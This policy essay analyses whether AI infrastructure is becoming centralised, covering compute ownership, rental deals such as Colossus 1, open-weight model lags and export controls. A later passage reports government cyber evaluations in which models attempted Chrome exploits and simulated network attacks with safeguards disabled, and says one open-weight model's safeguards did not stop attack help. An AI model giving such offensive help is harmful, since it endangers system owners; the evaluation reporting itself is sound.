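# Distributed or centralised control of AI infrastructure during a rapid rise in capability

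## Two views of AI infrastructure and what each predicts

AI infrastructure consists of specialised chips, the data centres that house them, the trained models, and the services people use to access those models. A few companies own most of the chips, and a few developers, some of them part of the same companies, train the most capable models. There are two broad views of how this concentration affects everyone else. In the utility view, AI infrastructure is like the electricity supply, a shared service that is expensive to build and whose benefits spread to its users. In the platform view, its owners gain lasting economic and political power over those who depend on it.

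The views are not strict opposites, since a service can reach everyone and still have one owner. But they predict different things, and the difference matters more when AI capability rises fast.

### The layers, and who holds them

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, pictures the industry as a stack. Huang (2026), in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, puts energy at the bottom, then chips, then the buildings and networks that join tens of thousands of chips into one machine, then models, then applications. Leaving energy aside, that gives four layers at which someone can hold power:

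- Chips supply compute, the capacity to train and run AI. Analysts add up different kinds of chip in H100-equivalents, where one unit equals one Nvidia H100.
- Data centres supply the chips with power, cooling and connections.
- Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds them and enough compute can run the model. If the developer lets anyone download them, it is an open-weight model.
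- Services are the chat applications and programming interfaces through which most people and companies reach a model that runs somewhere else.

Some layers of AI infrastructure are easier to share than others. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that compute is easy to meter and withhold, so private control is the normal outcome and pooling is the exception. Model weights are hard to meter or withhold once a developer publishes them, because copies cost almost nothing and nobody can recall them.

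At each layer, ownership, use, access and control can each be concentrated among a few parties or spread across many. Ownership is legal title. Use refers to whose work the chips or models are doing. Access is the ability to use a system, and control is the ability to decide who uses it, on what terms and for what purpose.

Ownership, use, access and control of AI infrastructure can be split among different parties, as they are at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to xAI, an AI developer that is now part of SpaceX. In 2026 Anthropic, a competing developer, agreed to rent the whole site (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. These figures come from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. xAI owns the chips, Anthropic uses them, and Anthropic's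 customers have access to the models that run on them. The two companies share control. Anthropic decides who may use its models and for what, but xAI can decline to renew the lease.

AI developers commonly rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes. Most of the world's AI compute belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The claim that "a few companies control AI" could therefore refer to different companies, depending on whether it is about AI models or the hardware they run on.

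### The utility view

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, stated the utility view plainly at an infrastructure conference in March 2026. He said intelligence would become "a utility, like electricity or water", and people would "buy it from us on a meter", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026) quotes him more fully, including his remark that buyers would use it for whatever they wanted. The meter counts tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

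On this view, demand for AI grows faster than the supply of chips, so sellers must either raise prices or turn customers away. If they build enough data centres, the price of AI falls until everyone can afford it, and most of the gain goes to buyers. IANS's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026) reports Altman's example of a laundromat operator who used ChatGPT for marketing, legal contracts and dealings with vendors. Altman expects AI to bring the greatest boom in small businesses the world has seen.

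Prices so far partly support this view. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when it came out in late 2022, and by March 2025 a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall. But that is the price of an old level of ability. Epoch found that the hourly price of chips rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026, because the leading developers were buying so much compute.

Altman does not claim that everything will spread evenly. At the same March event, he conceded that the balance between labour and capital is shifting, Fortune (2026) reported. In August he warned against a future in which a few powerful companies decide how AI develops, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. So the two camps agree that concentrated power over AI would be bad, but disagree about whether selling AI to everyone prevents it.

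### The platform view

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that selling AI widely is how power accumulates. In *Artificial Power*, the institute's survey of the industry, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) write that AI "is fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". They argue that since about 2012, developers have improved models largely by using more data and more compute. The largest technology companies own a disproportionate share of both, and of the routes by which products reach customers, so new developers need them. Microsoft backs OpenAI, for example, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. They also argue that an employer or government agency that adopts AI gains power over the workers and applicants it judges, who never chose the system and often cannot opt out or contest the result.

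In June 2025 Brennan and colleagues called the industry a bubble without a consistent revenue stream, a claim that has held up poorly. By Epoch's figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But the claim about power does not depend on the claim about revenue, and if anything it is stronger when the products sell.

They also listed six companies as the field's key players and noted that the list had changed little in two years. That observation has also held up. When Epoch chose five labs whose compute it would track fifteen months later, their owners or developers were five of the same six companies, all but Microsoft. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a list of the labs with the most compute would miss a challenger that needed little of it.

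### Wide access with a single controller

Electricity fits both views. Raghu Madabushi, an investor at National Grid Partners, recounts in Latitude Media that the high cost of building the early networks produced monopolies, which governments later regulated to ensure public access. Customers of such a company have access without control, because they can use electricity at any hour but someone else sets the price. Access and control vary separately, and everyday life has examples of all four combinations.

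| | Narrow access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| **Few controllers** | A private members' club: one committee decides who comes in, and few do | A city's water supply: one company serves every house |
| **Many controllers** | Garden swimming pools: each owner decides who swims, and most people have no pool | Bicycles: almost anyone can own one and ride it where they like |

Altman's metered intelligence belongs with the water supply, and a model that a developer keeps for its own staff belongs with the club. Small open-weight models that run on a laptop belong with the bicycles, but the largest open-weight models are closer to the swimming pools. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) treats openness as a matter of degree. A foreword to the study explains that a system with an open licence can still be out of reach for most people, because they lack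 the data, computing infrastructure and expertise needed to run it.

The internet is the usual example of infrastructure that ended up under distributed control. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, stresses that this was not inevitable. Telecommunications and computing companies had strong incentives to close the network, and it stayed open because particular people designed protocols that anyone could build on without permission. He wants something similar for AI research, although he admits that an open research commons would not match the budgets of the largest private labs.

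Wide access with narrow control is rarely a problem for water, because the company has legal duties to its customers and no interest in what they do with the water. But an AI company can see what its customers do, and some of them are building rival products. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could quietly degrade a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system on them. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski complains that the company assumed the decision was its own to make.

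*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, offers a more exact test. It accepts that concentrated control can make advanced capabilities widely available, but argues that this power is most problematic when the people affected cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain a review. A customer with four good suppliers can do most of these things even if no supplier has a legal duty to serve them.

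The word "utility" can therefore mislead. Altman uses it to mean a cheap metered product. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (Schneier on Security), the security researcher Bruce Schneier makes similar comparisons, to public roads and the postal service, but he argues for publicly funded models under an accountable agency, as a counterweight to companies like Altman's.

### What a rapid rise in capability changes

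In a rapid capability rise, AI capability grows much faster than before, for example because AI does much of the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why this could happen. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The compute available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. The number of AI researchers the world could run therefore grows about 25-fold a year (2.5 × 10). Once AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort starts to grow at close to the AI rate. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress could then fit into a decade.

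Human institutions would not speed up to match AI progress. By the paper's calculation, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if the events after 1925 had come ten times faster. Checks on a powerful company would also lag, since a competition case that takes four years would span forty years' worth of change at that pace.

A lead of a given number of months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of ability into one scale. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Among models without that training, the rate was 6 points a year. A four-month lead is therefore 2 points at the slower pace and 4.7 at the faster one. If the pace doubled again, to 28 points a year, the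 same lead would be 9.3 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

It is harder to say how much power a point brings. The second-best model may be good enough for most purposes, but a small advantage could decide the outcome of a contest between attackers and defenders of computer systems.

### Four questions that divide the views

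The two views predict different answers to the questions below, and each could be right about some of them. For example, the leading labs could take most of the world's compute while cheap models stay only months behind.

On the platform view, frontier AI, meaning the work of the labs with the most capable models, absorbs a growing share of compute, because better models bring in revenue that labs spend on chips to make still better models. On the utility view, compute stays spread across many kinds of user, from smaller developers to biology and robotics. At the end of 2025 the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half of the world's compute, but that can change quickly. In an illustration that Epoch calls naive, two labs together start with 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the world's total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about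 80% in five. A growing share would not by itself show which view is right, since a company that served the whole world would also need most of the chips.

If cheap models keep up with the best ones, buyers can switch to them, and no seller can charge much more than cost for long. The frontier gap measures how far behind the best models the best cheap or open-weight ones are. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put it at about four months, or 8 points on the index, for open-weight models in early 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months, but models arrive in jumps, so the length of a lag depends on how it is counted. The platform view predicts that the gap will widen as research speeds up, and the utility view predicts that it will hold or shrink.

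The views also differ on whether faster research stays inside the leading firm. Ideas spread when staff change jobs, and competitors can train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). If ideas spread faster than the leader advances, everyone's research speeds up together. But whoever controls the chips chooses whether to use them for serving customers or for research. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. The utility view would predict a shift in that direction. A lab that found its own AI more valuable as a researcher than as a product would have reason to shift compute towards research, and its customers would then get less of the best system, or get it later.

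The two views differ on whether customers can rely on continued access to AI. Altman told representatives of the G20 economies in September 2026 that using AI was "not negotiable", although governments could choose whether to build or rent their data centres. If he is right that countries must use AI, those that rent depend on their suppliers' continued goodwill. The utility view predicts that cut-offs will be rare and short, because suppliers want the business and customers can switch. Konwinski expects the opposite, a "permissioned frontier" where taking part depends on a few people's consent. Open-weight models offer some protection because nobody can recall a downloaded file, but a user who runs one on rented chips can still lose the lease.

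## Who owns and who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from TPUs, chips that Google designs for its own use. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute.

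No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against what each company spends on equipment. It converts every chip to H100-equivalents based on its peak number of 8-bit operations per second. By this measure, Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s, though the ratio can be quite different on real workloads.

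These estimates can move by several points. An earlier version from Epoch AI put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted about 1 million H100-equivalents of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the world total by around 5%. Correcting that error alone would raise a two-thirds share to about 70%. Both versions show a rise of seven or eight points, so the rise looks more reliable than the exact share.

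The ownership series stops at the end of 2025, so it is unclear whether the share has kept rising. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. A year earlier, nearly all of those chips would have gone to Google, but Broadcom, which ships them, has since made plans to sell some to outside customers such as Anthropic.

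China's share depends on what one counts. The 5% figure left out smuggled chips. In October 2026, Epoch published a later count by location, which found that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. Neither figure includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Who the chips work for

The hyperscalers rent out much of what they own, so the companies using the chips are often not the ones that own them. Epoch AI estimated how much compute five frontier labs were using in December 2025, whoever owned it. The last column below divides each estimate by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch's reference figure for all the compute then in operation.

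| Lab | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five labs together account for about 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, but that total is uncertain. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and some of those were not yet fully installed. Epoch AI gets 16 million by assuming that a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation. If it takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running, which raises OpenAI's share to about 15% and the five labs' share to about half. The five labs' share is therefore probably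 under half, but not by a wide margin.

Only some of the other half serves smaller developers and people running open-weight models. Google and Meta also use large numbers of chips to choose which posts, videos and adverts people see. Outside estimates from mid-2025 split Meta's compute roughly evenly between that work and frontier AI.

### How megawatts become chips

OpenAI has never published a count of its chips. It has published the electrical capacity of its data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to get from one to the other:

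1. Start with the 1,900 megawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025. Epoch is 90% confident that this means power for the computing equipment alone, without the building's cooling. After adjustments for rounding and possible error, the median is 1,950 megawatts.
2. Work out which chips the power feeds. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so Epoch assumes that each year's new capacity has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, with a delay of about a quarter.
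3. Divide the power by what each chip draws, including its share of the server and other equipment. An H100 takes about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. The newer GB200 takes about 2,090 watts, so a megawatt runs only about 480, but each is worth 2.53 H100s. The same megawatt therefore supplies about 1,210 H100-equivalents.
4. Add up the chips. The total is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 890 per megawatt across old and new chips.

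The first step has the most room for error. If OpenAI's number covers the whole building, the total falls to just over 1 million. A separate estimate based on spending supports the higher total. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at market prices implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The two methods agree less well for 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

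The estimate for Anthropic is less certain. It relies on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have cheaper chips or may have added most of its capacity late in the year.

### How quickly the labs' share could grow

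Epoch's illustration, in which OpenAI and Anthropic go from 20% of the world's compute to about 80% in five years, assumes that their compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total triples. Each year their share is therefore multiplied by 4/3, and after *t* years it is

share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

That gives 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. The share passes 40% after about two and a half years. About seven months after the fifth year, the two labs would be using every AI chip in the world, so growth in the share has to slow before then.

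The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If the labs' compute grew only 10% faster than the world's, their share would take more than seven years to double. Recent figures are closer to the original assumption. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the compute in newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold. Spending is only a rough guide to compute, especially in a year when rental prices rose.

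A lack of money is the most obvious thing that could stop this growth. Once the labs use most of the existing chips, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds new ones. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch calculates that keeping up fourfold growth from there would require spending to more than double every year, even though computing power keeps getting cheaper. Two such years would take annual spending past $4 trillion. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

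By mid-2026 the hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to overtake their operating cash flow, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which leaves them less room to increase spending than they had before. A case study of Anthropic in the same collection concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first obstacle. A lab whose budget stopped growing would still gain compute each year, because it would keep adding chips and the new ones would be better.

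The trend could also end because most of the chips the labs would need belong to companies with their own AI models, and those companies could decide to keep the chips for themselves.

### Renting from a competitor

So far, competitors have been willing to rent data centres to each other. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that belongs to xAI's parent SpaceX, Anthropic was short of chips and SpaceX was having trouble using the site. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic made subscribers use up their allowance faster during the hours when Europe and America are both at work. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that communication delays and mismatched chips made it hard to connect Colossus 1 to SpaceX's other data centres.

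The deal has grown since. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' US securities filings. In June SpaceX reported a price of $1.25 billion a month, under terms that would have let either side leave by early November. In October Anthropic reported two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Leaving still takes 90 days' notice, but neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other.

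At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX depends on the arrangement too. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting compute to those two companies. Google also rents chips to Anthropic and rents other chips from SpaceX, while competing with both.

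On the utility view, this shows spare capacity going to whoever can make best use of it, even a rival, which seems right for 2026. But Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that the lease's short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". An owner that asks for a short lease keeps the option of taking its chips back, which is worth more when capability rises quickly. If the owner believed its own lab was about to pull ahead, it might prefer the chips to the rent. Anthropic would then have about three months to replace one of its largest suppliers in a market with little spare capacity.

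### Why compute is easier to govern than models or ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that make compute unusually governable. It is detectable, because a large data centre needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Unlike a published idea, it is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. It is quantifiable, since anyone with access can count chips and look up their specifications. Its supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produces.

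They rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished models, on the same properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained models | Low | Medium | Low | High |

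The American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. AI chips are easier to control because a government can find them, limit who gets them and check what it has allowed.

The four properties that make compute possible to regulate are equally useful to a private owner and to a government with bad intentions, and they could give the owners of compute power over everyone else. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the risks of governing compute, and recommend exempting small-scale computing.

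Detection also has limits. By September 2026, Epoch's satellite images and permit records covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute. Finding a building also does not reveal whose work runs inside it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses compute without something like the identity checks that banks make on their customers.

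### Horinger and Colossus 2

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows how much outsiders can learn about a data centre from purchased satellite images. The number and size of the cooling units on and around Huawei's buildings at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, indicate how much heat the buildings can shed, and so how much power their computers can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred fan blades and a plume of water vapour suggested that three of them were running.

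Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, which puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so this is only a rough estimate of the site's size.

Even the top of that range is small next to SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger, one of China's biggest, has about 7% of Colossus 2's compute. It now has about as much compute as the world's largest site had in August 2024, a Google data centre that Epoch AI puts at 80,000 H100-equivalents. The record has doubled every seven months since then. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

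China's AI compute is limited more by chips than by electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data centres of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap than the one in AI compute. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a little over half OpenAI's figure. American export controls hold back Huawei's chips, and its supply of the fast memory they need is even tighter. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028.

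More Chinese sites are planned. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes one for DeepSeek, a leading developer of open-weight models. The site would use 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch's projections count each as about half an H100, so the finished site would have around 80,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what Horinger has today.

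### What each view can claim

The ownership figures better support the platform view. Five companies hold most of the compute, their share rose by about eight percentage points in under two years, and China is too far behind in hardware to offset them soon. Nearly three-quarters of the compute sold since 2022 is in one country, so a single government has legal reach over most of it.

The evidence on who uses the chips gives more support to the utility view. Owners rent to competitors on a huge scale, and the top labs probably still used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, because newer hardware moves data faster. But it also found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than supply, and in a shortage the owners decide which customers have to wait.

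## Open-weight models and whether cheaper models catch up

Customers who have to wait for a frontier lab's models, or cannot afford them, can use an open-weight model instead. How much they lose by doing so depends on how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones (those whose developers keep the weights private) by an average of only 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap has sometimes closed. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September. Epoch's average for early 2026 is slightly longer, at four months, but well within that interval.

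By the most recent figure, open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but it grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model came out. The lag on any one date therefore depends on how recent the last release was, so averages over several months are more informative.

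Raschka measured a three-month gap on 3 December 2026, though some people had expected it to have closed by then. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the lag would reach zero around that date. He had doubts about this line, and when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period.

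Open-weight models are further behind on some skills. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, does about as well in cyber security as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which dates that finding to October 2026, also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

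It is unclear whether open-weight models are falling further behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's figure three months later is at the top of AISI's range, but the two used different tests, so I would not treat the difference as a trend.

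US government testers have been less impressed by open-weight models in general. In spring 2026 they judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind the US frontier, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. That is twice Epoch's average lag for the same months.

### How test scores become a lag in months

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch assumes that results on any benchmark follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, and estimates the abilities that best fit all the results. Combining benchmarks matters because no single one stays useful for long. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to judge every past model on one set of tests, since each benchmark is the product of a particular era.

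To get from scores to months, Epoch AI did the following for January to May 2026:

1. For each day, find the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. Recalculate the index many times on random resamples of the test results. This shows how much each score could have differed by chance.
3. Look back for the most recent date on which the best model of the time was not significantly better than this open-weight model. A past leader counts as caught if the open-weight model beats it in at least 5% of the resamples.
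4. Count the days since that date, and average the count over the whole period.

Step 3 favours the open-weight models because Epoch's rule can count a near-tie as catching up. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. By these scores alone, K2.6 had still not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro at the end of May, so it was more than six months behind. But each score is uncertain by several points, so the rule can count the two models as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

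The strict rule also explains most of the mismatch between a four-month lag and an 8-point gap (90% interval 7 to 11), because it gives a lag of six months, which is about how long the frontier takes to rise 8 points. Four months is the better figure for a buyer who needs a roughly equal model, while six months is better for anyone asking when open-weight models pass an old leader.

### Models that the labs have not released

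Both figures probably understate the gap. Epoch can only score models that enough people have tested in public, and the leading closed labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a lab's staff start using a model three months before the lab sells it, an open-weight model that is four months behind the public version is seven months behind what the staff have. The longer gap is the relevant one if the staff use the model to speed up their research.

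Open-weight developers hold models back too, though the known delays are short. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights.

Epoch gives a second reason to think the gap is larger. Open-weight models tend to trail closed models by more on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise their public scores.

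Even so, the gap between released models has not widened in the way the platform view predicts. On Epoch's index it averaged 7 points up to October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at 5 points on 1 September. Mozilla also used data from METR, which evaluates AI models, to compare the length of task that models can complete. Open-weight models were 4.4 months behind, but their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. I would not put much weight on this projection, given what happened to Dborin's line.

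### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the leading American models, in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding. In Arena's broader text ranking, it placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less. Axios adds that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. That lag was shorter than DeepSeek-R1's 130 days in January 2025 but longer than Llama 3.1's 71 days in 2024.

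*Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Few users own that many chips, so most people reach such a model through a company that hosts it. Open weights still weaken the developer's control, because any host can offer the same model. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that went through OpenAI's programming interface at the end of March.

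Competition of this kind should hold down prices, and there are signs that it does. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on cyber tasks that both could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. By October the difference between top models was smaller. Moonshot charged the same for K3.1 Pro as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol, and half what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

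K3 did much worse in cyber security than in general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results of joint testing by the British and American government institutes. One test used 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser and measured how far each model got towards exploiting them. The leading American models averaged 76% and K3 averaged 32%. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, although K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

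The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so ordinary customers get less from those models than the tests showed. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, and once anyone can download the weights, no developer can add lasting safeguards or cut off people who misuse the model.

### Distillation

A week after K3's release, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is cheaper than working out good answers from scratch. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of using millions of exchanges with American models to distill them.

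The public evidence for the US claims of IP theft is thin. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who say so, some of whom also credit K3's own technical innovations. Fable 5 had come out only about five weeks earlier, which limits how much Moonshot could have used it for K3, though the company could have used older Claude models for longer.

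The Decoder suggests that the cyber results support the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacking computer systems, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of general knowledge and programming but little about exploits. A model trained on them would be strong in general but weak in cyber, as K3 was. But a developer that had spent little effort on cyber would get the same result. Moonshot also improved quickly. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro, which came three months after K3, as a further-trained version of that model and lists software security among its strengths.

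How much distillation contributes matters for the two views because it determines who controls how fast the follower improves. A developer that depends on a stronger model's answers can learn only from models the leader sells access to, so the leader could widen the gap by screening customers more strictly or keeping its best model to itself. Neither step would affect a developer with good methods of its own. The record since 2023 fits either account. Epoch AI found that every frontier model in that period came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

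### The rule on remote use of chips

Moonshot also depends on American chips. Kratsios alleged that it had used Nvidia's GB300, which US export controls cover. Nvidia's chief disagreed with the White House's account (Stan 2026, *White House*). Chinese labs can use such chips without importing them by renting data centres in other countries.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips by requiring a licence for chips in data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or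 more, if it loses this access entirely.

Less frequent releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. With a major release every six months, its newest major model is three months old on average. A release every twelve months would raise that average to six months, adding three months to the average lag. Smaller updates like K3.1 Pro would make up some of the difference.

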